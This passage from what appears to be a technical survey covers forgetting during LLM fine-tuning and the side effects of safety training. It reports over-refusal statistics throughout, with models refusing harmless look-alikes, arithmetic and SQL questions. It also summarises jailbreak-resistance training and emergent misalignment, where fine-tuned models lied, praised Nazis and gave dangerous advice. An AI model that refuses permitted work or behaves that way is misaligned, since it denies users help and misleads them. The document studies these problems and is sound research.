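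Chen and colleagues found a looser link between forgetting and KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.52 across tasks, models and methods. After GRPO on Countdown, the small Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 but had lost nothing on the other tests. The small Qwen model, trained on its own MMLU answers, had a divergence of 3.0 but had lost 14 points. Divergence adds up over a response, so values from tasks with answers of different lengths may not be comparable. Even so, a low divergence on the new task does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities, which is to be expected when divergence is measured only on the training prompts.

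### Why the two KL directions forget differently

Lambert notes that supervised training minimises KL(target ‖ model), while reinforcement learning minimises KL(model ‖ target). The first penalises a model more heavily for losing behaviours it had, so one might expect supervised training to cause less forgetting.

Chen and colleagues used bell curves on a line to show when this expectation fails. Their target has two modes, or clusters of outputs. The old mode represents existing knowledge, and the new mode represents the new task. If the model is a single curve, the expectation holds. By the time the model's overlap with the new mode has risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old mode has fallen by 0.64 with the target first and by 0.70 with the model first. If the model has two curves, one of them already near the old mode, the result reverses. Overlap with the old mode then falls by 0.12 with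 the target first and by close to zero with the model first.

When the target comes first, every sample comes from the new mode, where the model has little probability. Training stretches the nearer curve to cover the samples and takes weight from the old curve. When the model comes first, the samples come from both of its curves. Samples from the old curve already fit the target and barely change the model, while samples from the other curve move that curve towards the new mode. Even then, the model loses some of the old mode if the new one starts far enough away.

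In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove theorems about this picture. Their model gives the old mode weight β and the new mode weight 1 − β, and the target gives the old mode weight α. They distinguish losing the old mode's weight from distorting its shape.

Supervised training on new data alone drives β to zero, even if both modes already have the right shape. When the modes do not overlap, the loss is ln(1/(1 − β)) plus a constant, so any weight on the old mode only makes it worse. When they do overlap, the log-odds φ of the old mode change at the rate

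$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new data}}\left[\Pr(\text{old mode}\mid y)\right]-\beta$$

The first term is how often the model misclassifies new data as old. For two bell curves δ standard deviations apart, it is at most ½√(β/(1 − β))·exp(−δ²/8). With β = 0.5 and δ = 6, this bound is about 0.006, far too small to offset the −0.5.

When the model is the first argument of the divergence and the target includes the old mode, the best value of β is α. If the old mode already has the right shape, the gradient that could distort it shrinks exponentially as the modes move apart.

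The two results use different targets as well as different KL directions. If the target includes the old mode, the KL divergence with the target first is also smallest at β = α, and if α is zero, both directions discard the old mode. The theorem therefore assumes much of what it seems to explain. Assuming that the target includes the old mode is reasonable for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the optimum there is a reweighted copy of the reference policy.

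In supervised training, replay changes the optimum, so if a fraction λ of the data is old, β settles at λ. With the model first in the KL divergence, replay leaves the optimum unchanged but makes batches without old behaviour less likely. If β has fallen to 1%, a batch of 64 samples from the model contains nothing from the old mode 53% of the time, and that training step uses only new behaviour. Giving each sample a 10% chance of coming from old data instead lowers this to 0.06%. Reweighting the samples then keeps the average gradient the same, and no sample's weight exceeds 1.11.

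The mixture has no prompts, so it is a limited guide to language models. It implies that 1% replay would leave the old mode with 1% of the weight, but Bethune and colleagues found that 1% replay largely prevented forgetting. A language model can usually distinguish old tasks from new ones by their prompts, so it can learn new responses without taking probability away from the old ones.

### A moving target for supervised training

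Developers who already have good answers from another author may not want to discard them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, keep such answers but approach them in stages. Their method, Anchored Learning, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the new answers in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Return to the original model and, for each token in the training data, mix the current model's raw scores with the frozen copy's in equal parts.
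3. Train the current model to match the resulting probabilities for five passes over the data.
4. Compute a new mixture from the updated model and repeat, for five rounds in all.

The table gives percentage accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two new tasks, iGSM (synthetic school mathematics) and MedCalc (medical calculations). "General" is the average score, calculated from the paper's results, on six other tests of knowledge, coding and arithmetic.

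| Method | iGSM | General | MedCalc | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.4 | 57.1 | 13.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised training | 100.0 | 1.7 | 57.4 | 2.6 |
| Same, a tenth of the learning rate | 93.0 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 47.8 |
| Same, with a KL penalty | 60.6 | 11.9 | 35.6 | 9.2 |
| Own answers, sampled once | 25.0 | 57.1 | 21.6 | 52.7 |
| Own answers, sampled repeatedly | 29.4 | 56.8 | 29.0 | 51.5 |
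| Anchored Learning | 93.6 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 51.1 |

Anchored Learning gained 75.2 points on iGSM and lost 3.8 on the general tests. The fairest comparison is with the lower learning rate, which achieved almost the same gains and lost only three or four points more. The fixed KL penalty did badly on both measures, but it was tested at only one penalty weight, 0.2.

Wang and colleagues prove that each mixture stays within a limited KL divergence of the current model, but this does not fully explain the result. If the model matched every mixture exactly, its scores after five rounds would be a blend weighted 97% toward those of the frozen copy, which had lost nearly all its general ability. The benefit must come from imperfect matching, or from the model reaching similar answers on the training data while changing less elsewhere. The method takes 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary supervised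 training.

After training on iGSM, MedCalc and instruction following in turn, the model that used Anchored Learning scored 70.0% on iGSM, and the model that used the lower learning rate scored 33.0%. Their general scores were almost equal, at 51.8% and 52.3% respectively.

### Rewriting answers in the model's own words

Another way to use an outside answer is to have the model paraphrase it. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) introduced this as Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning. The original model rewrites a reference answer in its own words, given the question. Simple checks filter out bad rewrites, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest. This is meant to teach the model the task without losing general instruction following or safety.

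A 2026 method by Shenfeld and others has the same name but continues to sample from the model during training. The model answers a question, and a copy of it that is also given an expert's demonstration supplies the target probabilities. In their mixture analysis, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that the trained model keeps as much of the old mode as the copy does when given the demonstration.

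All the experiments so far in this section trained models on ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues used two safety benchmarks, among others, to test for forgetting, but did not train any model to be safer. Evidence on safety training itself comes from a smaller group of 2026 papers.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) instructs a reasoning model to refuse, removes unsafe responses with a classifier, and trains the model on the remaining refusals and its ordinary answers to harmless requests. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this fixed dataset with fresh samples. In its method, OPSA, the model answers without any special instruction, and a frozen copy that is given one supplies target probabilities for every token. For harmless requests, the copy is instructed to be helpful.

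They compared both methods against training on safe answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows their results averaged over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Reasoning and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| Larger model's answers | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| *ThinkSafe*, own answers | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
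| OPSA, fresh samples | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

Training the models on their own answers instead of the larger model's made them much safer but recovered only one point of their lost reasoning performance. OPSA recovered most of the rest. Its advantage may not come from fresh samples alone, because Fu and colleagues also chose the best of 30 refusal instructions and trained on full probability distributions, while *ThinkSafe* trains on single answers.

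The OPSA paper gives a plausible reason for the method's smaller side effects. The safety-prompted copy and the original model differ mainly in the first ten tokens of a response, where words such as "Sure" commit the model to complying. OPSA's training signal is strongest at those tokens, whereas supervised training teaches the model to imitate the whole answer.

Both methods caused over-refusal. Models trained with either one refused far more harmless requests than models trained on the larger model's answers, although the latter had also learned much less about refusing harmful ones. One 1.7-billion-parameter model refused 11.9% of harmless requests when trained with OPSA, compared with 4.6% when trained with *ThinkSafe*.

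In the safety methods, too, the source of the samples and the direction of KL are separate choices. *PolicyAlign* (2026) and Fu and colleagues both train on the model's own samples. *PolicyAlign* puts the model first in the KL term, to discourage behaviour that the safety-prompted copy would avoid, while Fu and colleagues use an equal mixture of both directions.

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) targets unhelpful answers to sensitive questions. The model rewrites the question to bring out a legitimate need, uses the rewritten question to revise its first answer, and is trained on the revisions that a judge model rates as more helpful. Before training, the judge preferred the revised answers of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in 70.1% of cases and the originals in 3.7%, with no difference in harmfulness. After training, most of the model families tested gave more helpful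 answers without becoming less safe.

### What the model's own answers cannot supply

Training a model on its own outputs can only teach it what it sometimes does already. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the original model solved 18% of the iGSM problems, and training on its own correct solutions raised this only to 25%, or 29% with repeated sampling. Occasional success can be enough if training continues long enough. GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on Countdown by 60 points, more than twice the gain from training on a larger model's answers. But if the model succeeded in one attempt out of 10,000, five attempts at each of Chen and colleagues' 10,000 training puzzles would yield only about five correct answers.

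In safety training, the skill a model lacks may be refusal. *ThinkSafe* assumes that earlier training has taught the model what is unsafe, which may not hold for a model fresh from pretraining. Fu and colleagues measured how often an instruction turned the frozen copy's unsafe answers into safe ones. In all three models they tested, training worked better when this rate was higher, so a copy that no instruction can make refuse would be of little use for training. The smaller of two Mistral models in the *SHARD* experiments had a similar problem. When asked to revise an answer, it mostly repeated its original response pattern, and the judge preferred the original more than twice as often as the revision.

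The model's existing faults also survive, as they do under a KL penalty, unless a classifier or human reviewer filters them out of the training answers.

A safety instruction can also reintroduce the style mismatch that comes from training on another author's text. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that a copy of the model given such an instruction differs from the original in style as well as safety, so much of the training signal falls on irrelevant tokens. The copy's guidance also breaks down late in a response if the model has already begun to comply with a harmful request. The paper's remedy is to train only on selected parts of each response.

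## Harmless examples in refusal training

Fu and colleagues trained models to refuse using the models' own answers, but the models still refused far more harmless requests than before. Over-refusal also depends on which harmless requests are in the training data.

Besides harmful requests with refusals, the training data usually include harmless requests with helpful answers, which are the anchor data. With D_h for the harmful set and D_b for the harmless one, the loss is

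$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{(x,y)\in D_h}\ell(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{(x,y)\in D_b}\ell(x,y)$$

where ℓ(x, y) is the cross-entropy on response y to request x, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two sets. Any rule that separates the two sets will lower this loss, whether or not it has anything to do with harm.

### Learning the wrong difference

Suppose a model computes a refusal score from four features of a request, each present or absent. One is harmful intent, and the other three are surface features, such as a role-play framing, the phrase "explain the steps" and the word "kill". The score is a constant plus the weights of the features present, and the model refuses if the score is above zero. The harmful training requests have all four features. Training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give harmful examples a score of at least 1 and harmless ones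 a score of at most −1.

| Harmless training examples | Weight on intent | Weight on each surface feature | Constant | Score of a harmless look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with none of the features | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 (refused) |
| The same, plus requests with all three surface features | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 (answered) |

When the harmless examples are easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, the model can spread weight over every difference between the two sets. Adding thousands more easy examples would not change this, but adding one harmless request that resembles a harmful one does. A real model has to infer intent from the wording and sometimes gets it wrong, so relying on intent alone will let through some harmful requests that a cruder rule would have caught.

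*Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured the gradient overlap between 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The gradients of the harmful prompts and the look-alikes overlapped strongly, and the overlap hardly weakened during safety training, even though the training data included 20,000 ordinary instructions.

Those data followed a 2023 recipe from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, which had found that a model would often respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts if about 5% of its fine-tuning examples were refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeated this with 1,000 refusals and 20,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests with answers. The larger two of its three models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of look-alikes rose above 20%.

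Ten examples can be enough to teach a model to refuse. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on ten examples from each of three safety datasets. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%, depending on the dataset.

Ten harmful examples were not enough to teach the model when not to refuse. After training on all 959 examples in the R1-ACT dataset, the model answered 81.2% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. After training on only ten harmful examples from R1-ACT, it answered 43.8%. The smaller number of examples may explain part of this drop. With DirectRefusal, which contains only harmful requests, the model answered about 50% whether it was trained on 1,000 examples or ten, but with the third dataset, cutting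 training to ten examples lowered the rate from 49.2% to 30.2%.

### Harmful requests with the harm removed

Xue and colleagues looked for refusal triggers, their term for harmless wording that a model learns to refuse. To produce them, they had GPT-4o rewrite the requests in the harmful training data to remove the harm. To check that no harm remained, they asked GPT-4o to answer each rewritten request and repeated the rewriting if it refused.

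They also had GPT-4o reword the triggers at three levels. Level 1 keeps every person, object and action, level 2 may drop one, and level 3 may drop any number. At level 3, the request about retrieving papers from a filing cabinet became "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

The table shows the percentage of these harmless requests that the uncensored Llama 3 model and a Llama 2 model refused. The Llama 2 model was trained on refusals that began with a few words of compliance, which was meant to teach it to stop even after it had started to comply.

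| Request | Llama 3, before | α = 1 | α = 0.2 | Llama 2, before | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

Refusals became less frequent as the requests moved away from the harmful originals. But with no harmless examples (α = 1), the Llama 3 model refused nearly everything at every level, so it had learned something much broader than refusing particular phrases.

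To see whether the same pattern holds inside the model, Xue and colleagues compared the Llama 2 model's activations on ordinary requests from the Koala chat dataset with its activations on the triggers. They used the final token of each request and averaged the cosine similarity from layer 15 onwards. The requests the model refused were more similar to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were. This fits the explanation, but a trigger shares most of its wording with the harmful request it came from, so closeness to the harmful requests might predict refusals just as well.

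### Replacing general examples with matched ones

If triggers cause over-refusal, they should also make good anchor data. Xue and colleagues trained models on the same harmful requests plus either about 22,000 Alpaca examples or 248 examples built from the triggers. The table's first five rows show the percentage of harmless requests the models refused, and the last two show attack success, the percentage of harmful requests they did not refuse.

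| Test | Llama 3, before | Alpaca | Matched | Qwen2.5, before | Alpaca | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, ordinary chat | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 | 3.33 | 43.33 | 15 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10 | 96 | 56 | 6 | 90 | 75 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 | 0 | 30.4 | 0 |
| SQL database questions | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 | 0 | 74.1 | 0.8 |
| OR-Bench, hard look-alikes | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 | 10.39 | 99.55 | 51.55 |
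| SorryBench, attack success | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 | 90.67 | 0.45 | 4.85 |
| HEx-PHI, attack success | 84.55 | 0 | 2.12 | 87.88 | 0.30 | 3.64 |

The matched examples reduced refusals on every test, though there were about 90 times fewer of them, but they also led to a somewhat higher attack success rate. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original model's level, but in these runs it did so on none of the five tests, and on one test with each of the two other training methods they tried. The model still refused more than half of the hard look-alikes.

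A keyword search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" identified the refusals. It misses evasive answers that avoid those phrases and can count an answer as a refusal when the model apologises and then complies. The refusal and attack success rates are therefore approximate.

Surface cues alone don't easily explain the 95.75% refusal rate on school mathematics, because arithmetic problems look nothing like requests to steal documents. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a Llama 3 model trained on a similar amount of Alpaca data answered between 59% and 94% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones on five tests. Some other part of the setup, such as the weight α or the length of training, probably contributed to the high refusal rate.

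The collapse also did not occur when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward and a KL penalty. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the Llama 3 model refused no mathematics problems and only 2.1% of SQL questions. It still refused 98.48% of the hard look-alikes, whereas the model trained with matched data refused 57.09%. But matching reduced safety more in this setting, raising attack success on SorryBench from 8.22% to 25.33%.

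The comparison with Alpaca changes the number and source of the examples as well as their similarity to the harmful requests. A smaller experiment varied the similarity by building the harmless examples from the level 2 or level 3 rewordings. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% with the original triggers to 54.56% with level 2 and 60.34% with level 3, while attack success on SorryBench fell from 7.95% to 3.46% and 4.23%, respectively. Level 2 drops at most one element of the request, but most of the benefit disappeared. Harmless examples on the same general subject may not be close enough.

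Sentence-form neighbours play a similar role in unlearning, but they are easier to produce for refusal training. Each harmful request already contains the wording of its best neighbour, so a developer can create the anchor data by editing the harmful requests.

### Harmless requests framed as attacks

People who want to get around a model's refusals often wrap a harmful request in a story, a role or a hypothetical situation. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained models to resist such attacks and measured how the models then responded to harmless requests framed the same way.

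They sampled 64 model responses to each of 5,000 attack prompts and had three judge models vote on whether each response was harmful. They kept the prompts that succeeded sometimes but not always, and paired each with one of the model's own safe responses. In some runs, they alternated these with an equal number of harmless prompts framed as attacks, paired with the model's own helpful answers. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

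| Training data | Attacks that succeed | Attack-like harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest half of the attacks | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| The same, plus attack-like harmless prompts | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random half of the attacks | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| The same, plus attack-like harmless prompts | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

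When the training data contained only attacks, the model over-refused even though every training response was on-policy, meaning the model had generated it. Adding the harmless prompts cut refusals by about a third to a half or more, but raised the rate of successful attacks by three to five percentage points. Results for a 3-billion-parameter model were similar, except that it still refused 52% to 66% of attack-like harmless prompts after mixed training.

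Gupta and colleagues argue that plain harmless prompts would not have helped, because over-refusal occurs on prompts that look like attacks. Their experiments do not settle this, because they included training on plain prompts alone but not on plain prompts mixed with the attacks. Some of the improvement could therefore come from adding harmless examples of any kind.

Training on the most successful half of the attacks made the model safer than training on a random half, but it also led to more over-refusal once the harmless prompts were included. The choice of harmful examples therefore affects the side effects too.

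### Separating the two kinds before training

A few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones may have little influence in a large dataset. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, adding 250 of these look-alikes to the 20,000 Alpaca instructions improved results on some tests but not others. The paper proposes using look-alikes in a separate stage before refusal training, where the model learns to give them different activations from harmful prompts at a middle layer while the later layers stay frozen. The loss gives the most weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate. The training signal comes mainly from each prompt's label, and a weak cross-entropy term helps preserve general ability.

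| Model and measure | Refusals and Alpaca | Plus look-alikes | Separation stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OR-Bench answered | 34 | 53 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PHTest answered | 80 | 83 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safe on harmful prompts | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B, OR-Bench answered | 59 | 59 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B, PHTest answered | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| Llama-3-8B, safe on harmful prompts | 93 | 91 | 91 |

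OR-Bench and PHTest contain only harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and neither supplied training prompts. The separation stage had its own side effects. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 45% to 39%, and a judge model rated the resulting model's answers better than those of the ordinary safety-trained model in only 46% of comparisons.

These results are compatible with those of Xue and colleagues, because the two studies used different harmless data. Xue and colleagues' harmless examples were all matched to harmful requests. The 250 look-alikes made up little more than 1% of the data and came from a separate benchmark, XSTest, rather than being derived from the harmful training requests.

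### Answers that explain the distinction

Developers can also change what the model learns to write. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 16,000 harmless prompts that seem harmful, in 44 categories. One model wrote each prompt around people, objects and ideas from existing harmful requests, a second assessed whether it was really harmful, and the first revised it using this feedback. They kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test pool refused it and a further check found it harmless.

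The training answers first distinguish safe from unsafe readings of the prompt, then answer the safe reading in detail and explain the concerns about the unsafe one. Zhang and colleagues added 1,300 such examples to 12,000 general ones and trained five pretrained models on the mixture. With Llama-3-8B, the share of useful responses to FalseReject's test prompts rose from 57.4% to 98.8%. On OR-Bench, which was produced by a different method, it rose from 44.6% to 64.7%. The safety score on SorryBench stayed about the same, at 95.6% compared with 94.7%.

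The scoring makes these numbers hard to compare with the others in this section. A safe partial answer counts as a success for both harmless and harmful prompts, so a model that gave every request the same cautious partial answer would score 100% on both. The training answers follow this cautious pattern. The high scores show that outright refusals became rare, but not that users got full answers.

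A model can also learn reasons for its refusals. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang et al., 2025) fine-tuned 15 pretrained models on 1,800 Alpaca examples and 200 harmful requests, with or without an explanation before each refusal. The harmless examples were the same in both cases. With explanations written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B answered 96% of XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, versus 64% without explanations. It complied with at most 1% of harmful requests in both cases.

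An explanation has to mention what is wrong with the request, which probably makes it harder for the model to rely on surface cues. Si and colleagues found GPT-4's explanations more effective than the pretrained model's own, possibly because a model without safety training explains harm poorly. This weakness may have outweighed the usual benefits of on-policy data.

Refusal can also spread to questions that have nothing to do with safety. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) took requests that models refuse as harmful or unanswerable and edited them slightly so that models would answer. The average difference in activations between the original and edited requests pointed in a similar direction for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. A classifier trained to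 separate harmful requests from their harmless versions also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with 80% to 86% accuracy.

When Son and colleagues trained models with FalseReject's method and then taught them to admit ignorance, general ability and factual accuracy fell substantially, but the reverse order preserved both. A set of harmless examples may therefore need ordinary factual questions as well as questions that only look harmful, though they did not test this.

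### The retain set of circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, did this with a loss close to that of RMU:

$$\mathcal{L}=\left(1-\tfrac{t}{2T}\right)\max\left(0,\cos(h_\theta(x_s),h_0(x_s))\right)+\tfrac{t}{2T}\left\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\right\|$$

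Here x_s is a harmful example, x_r is a retain example, and h_θ and h₀ are defined as in RMU. The formula omits a constant that multiplies both terms. The first term rotates the activations on harmful text until they are orthogonal to the original ones, and the second is activation matching. At step t of T, the ratio of the second weight to the first is t/(2T − t), so λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The anchor is therefore weakest at the start, when the model is changing fastest.

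The retain set contained ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset and requests from XSTest, including harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues added examples of the model refusing harmful requests, because it could already refuse and the first term could otherwise have damaged this ability. They also added harmful responses to the harmful set, leaving out the requests that led to them, so that the training affected the harmful output and not the model's reaction to the request.

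In an ablation, removing the refusals from the retain set made the model more resistant to attacks but reduced some of its general capability. The developers kept the refusals and accepted slightly less robustness. The ablation did not remove XSTest or UltraChat, so it does not show how much XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones contributed.

With the full retain set, the average success rate of ten kinds of attack and direct request on Llama 3 fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while its score for conversational ability hardly changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. Its refusal rate on 500 non-toxic requests from real users nearly tripled, from 2.2% to 6.2%, despite the look-alikes in the anchor data, though it remained low. On the same requests, a Mistral model's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, compared with 10.6% for a version trained against one specific attack.

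### Reasoning lost in safety training

In models that reason at length before answering, safety training can also damage that reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) calls the alignment tax on reasoning a "safety tax" and counts it as zero if performance does not fall. Its method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then applies reinforcement learning with several checkable rewards to examples of moderate difficulty.

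The term comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests for five passes, with no harmless examples. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which answers every request with the same short thought followed by a refusal, and a sample of SafeChain, which has long chains of reasoning. The table gives percentages. GPQA tests graduate-level science, and the average also includes two mathematics tests.

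| Model and measure | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, reasoning average | 63.4 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| s1.1, harmful answers | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled, GPQA | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek distilled, harmful answers | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO, GPQA | 49.5 | 34.9 | 41.4 |
| LIMO, harmful answers | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Training on short refusals made the models much safer but lowered their reasoning accuracy by about 15 to 31 points. Training on long reasoning reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less. The LIMO model lost eight points on GPQA without becoming any safer, so safety gains do not fully explain the accuracy losses.

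The DeepSeek model lost only one point with SafeChain, whose reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suggested that familiar data might do less damage. Xie and colleagues tested this by having a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 paraphrase three safety datasets, much as in Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning. They kept the original text wherever a paraphrase was too long or commented on the instructions. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and 38.3% on three safety tests.

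| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered more than half of the loss with two of the datasets but only a fifth with STAR-1, and the model stayed well below its original level with all three. A 32-billion-parameter version's reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% after training on the original DirectRefusal text, and to 60.1% after training on the rewritten text.

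When Xie and colleagues trained only small LoRA matrices on the rewritten DirectRefusal data, reasoning did not fall (59.2%) and safety reached 98.7%. The matching run on the original text left every score on the three safety tests unchanged, so the model evidently learned nothing about refusing. The comparison therefore can't show whether the rewriting or the smaller update protected reasoning.

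Over-refusal may account for part of the accuracy lost in safety training. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on DirectRefusal or STAR-1 often answered harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones with stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". They also cite over-refusal to explain why the trained models' answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with the original model's. A refused mathematics problem counts as wrong, even if the model could still have solved it.

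Harmless examples with full reasoning should counter this habit directly. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 12,000 reasoning examples, with or without 1,300 FalseReject prompts answered by DeepSeek-R1. Adding the FalseReject examples raised the model's safety score on SorryBench from 32.9% to 97.8%, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics went from 81.4% to 82.5%. This shows that a model can learn reasoning and safety together, but not that the same mixture would protect a finished reasoning model. The mathematics was also much easier than in the safety-tax experiments.

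## Penalties and mixed-in data compared directly

Studies of refusal training mostly vary the harmless examples, while studies of RLHF mostly vary the penalty. When one anchor looks better than another across these studies, the difference could be due to the model, the data or the anchor's weight. A few studies avoid this problem by testing penalties and mixed-in data in the same setting. They reverse the usual roles, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did. The training teaches a narrow task, and the anchor has to preserve the model's aligned behaviour.

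The narrow task is usually one that causes emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model's behaviour broadly worse. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Training on bad medical or financial advice has a similar effect. Emergent misalignment is a convenient test for anchors because it is a large side effect and easy to provoke. A good anchor should let the model learn the narrow task, even a harmful one, without changing its other behaviour.

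### Five defences on the same four datasets

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of 5,400 examples each. One contains insecure code, and the others contain subtly harmful advice on law, medicine and security. They asked general questions and had GPT-4o-mini score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

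They compared five kinds of defence:

- A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the original's, measured on the harmful training examples themselves.
- A feature-distance penalty, called LDIFS, uses the same examples but compares activations at every fifth layer.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way.
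- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and leaves this instruction out afterwards.
- Mixed-in data adds harmless requests with helpful answers from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic public collection. The standard amount was 5%.

The table gives percentages averaged over the four datasets, calculated from the paper's results. A high number in the last column is good because it means the model learned the task.

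| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Feature distance | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random harmless data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected data, refusals included | 2.3 | 17.0 | 36.4 |
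| Selected data, refusals removed | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
| Original model's own answers | 2.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 |

The KL penalty stopped nearly all the broad misalignment but also about half of the learning. Changing its weight did not solve this. At a weight of 0.03, the model learned the task almost fully (34.4% in the trained field) but still gave misaligned answers to 10.7% of general questions. At 0.3, the rates fell to 4.5% in the trained field and 0.04% on general questions. All the mixed-in data, by contrast, left learning of the task intact.

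### When a KL penalty blocks a harmless task

Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on harmless tasks. In one, they redefined the arithmetic operators, for example by swapping plus and times so that 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of this task. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. With random harmless data mixed in instead, accuracy stayed at 29% to 38%.

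A penalty on the training examples resists the change that training is meant to make, but the size of the effect is still surprising. Suppose the original model gives the correct new token a probability near zero. With KL(original‖trained) as the penalty, the combined loss on that token is lowest when the trained model gives it a probability of 1/(1 + λ), which is 91% for λ = 0.1. With the arguments reversed and an original probability of one in a million, the best value is about 69%. Neither penalty would keep the model from learning. Perhaps the penalty's effective weight was larger than the nominal 0.1, for instance because the code sums it over tokens, or perhaps one pass over the data was too little training.

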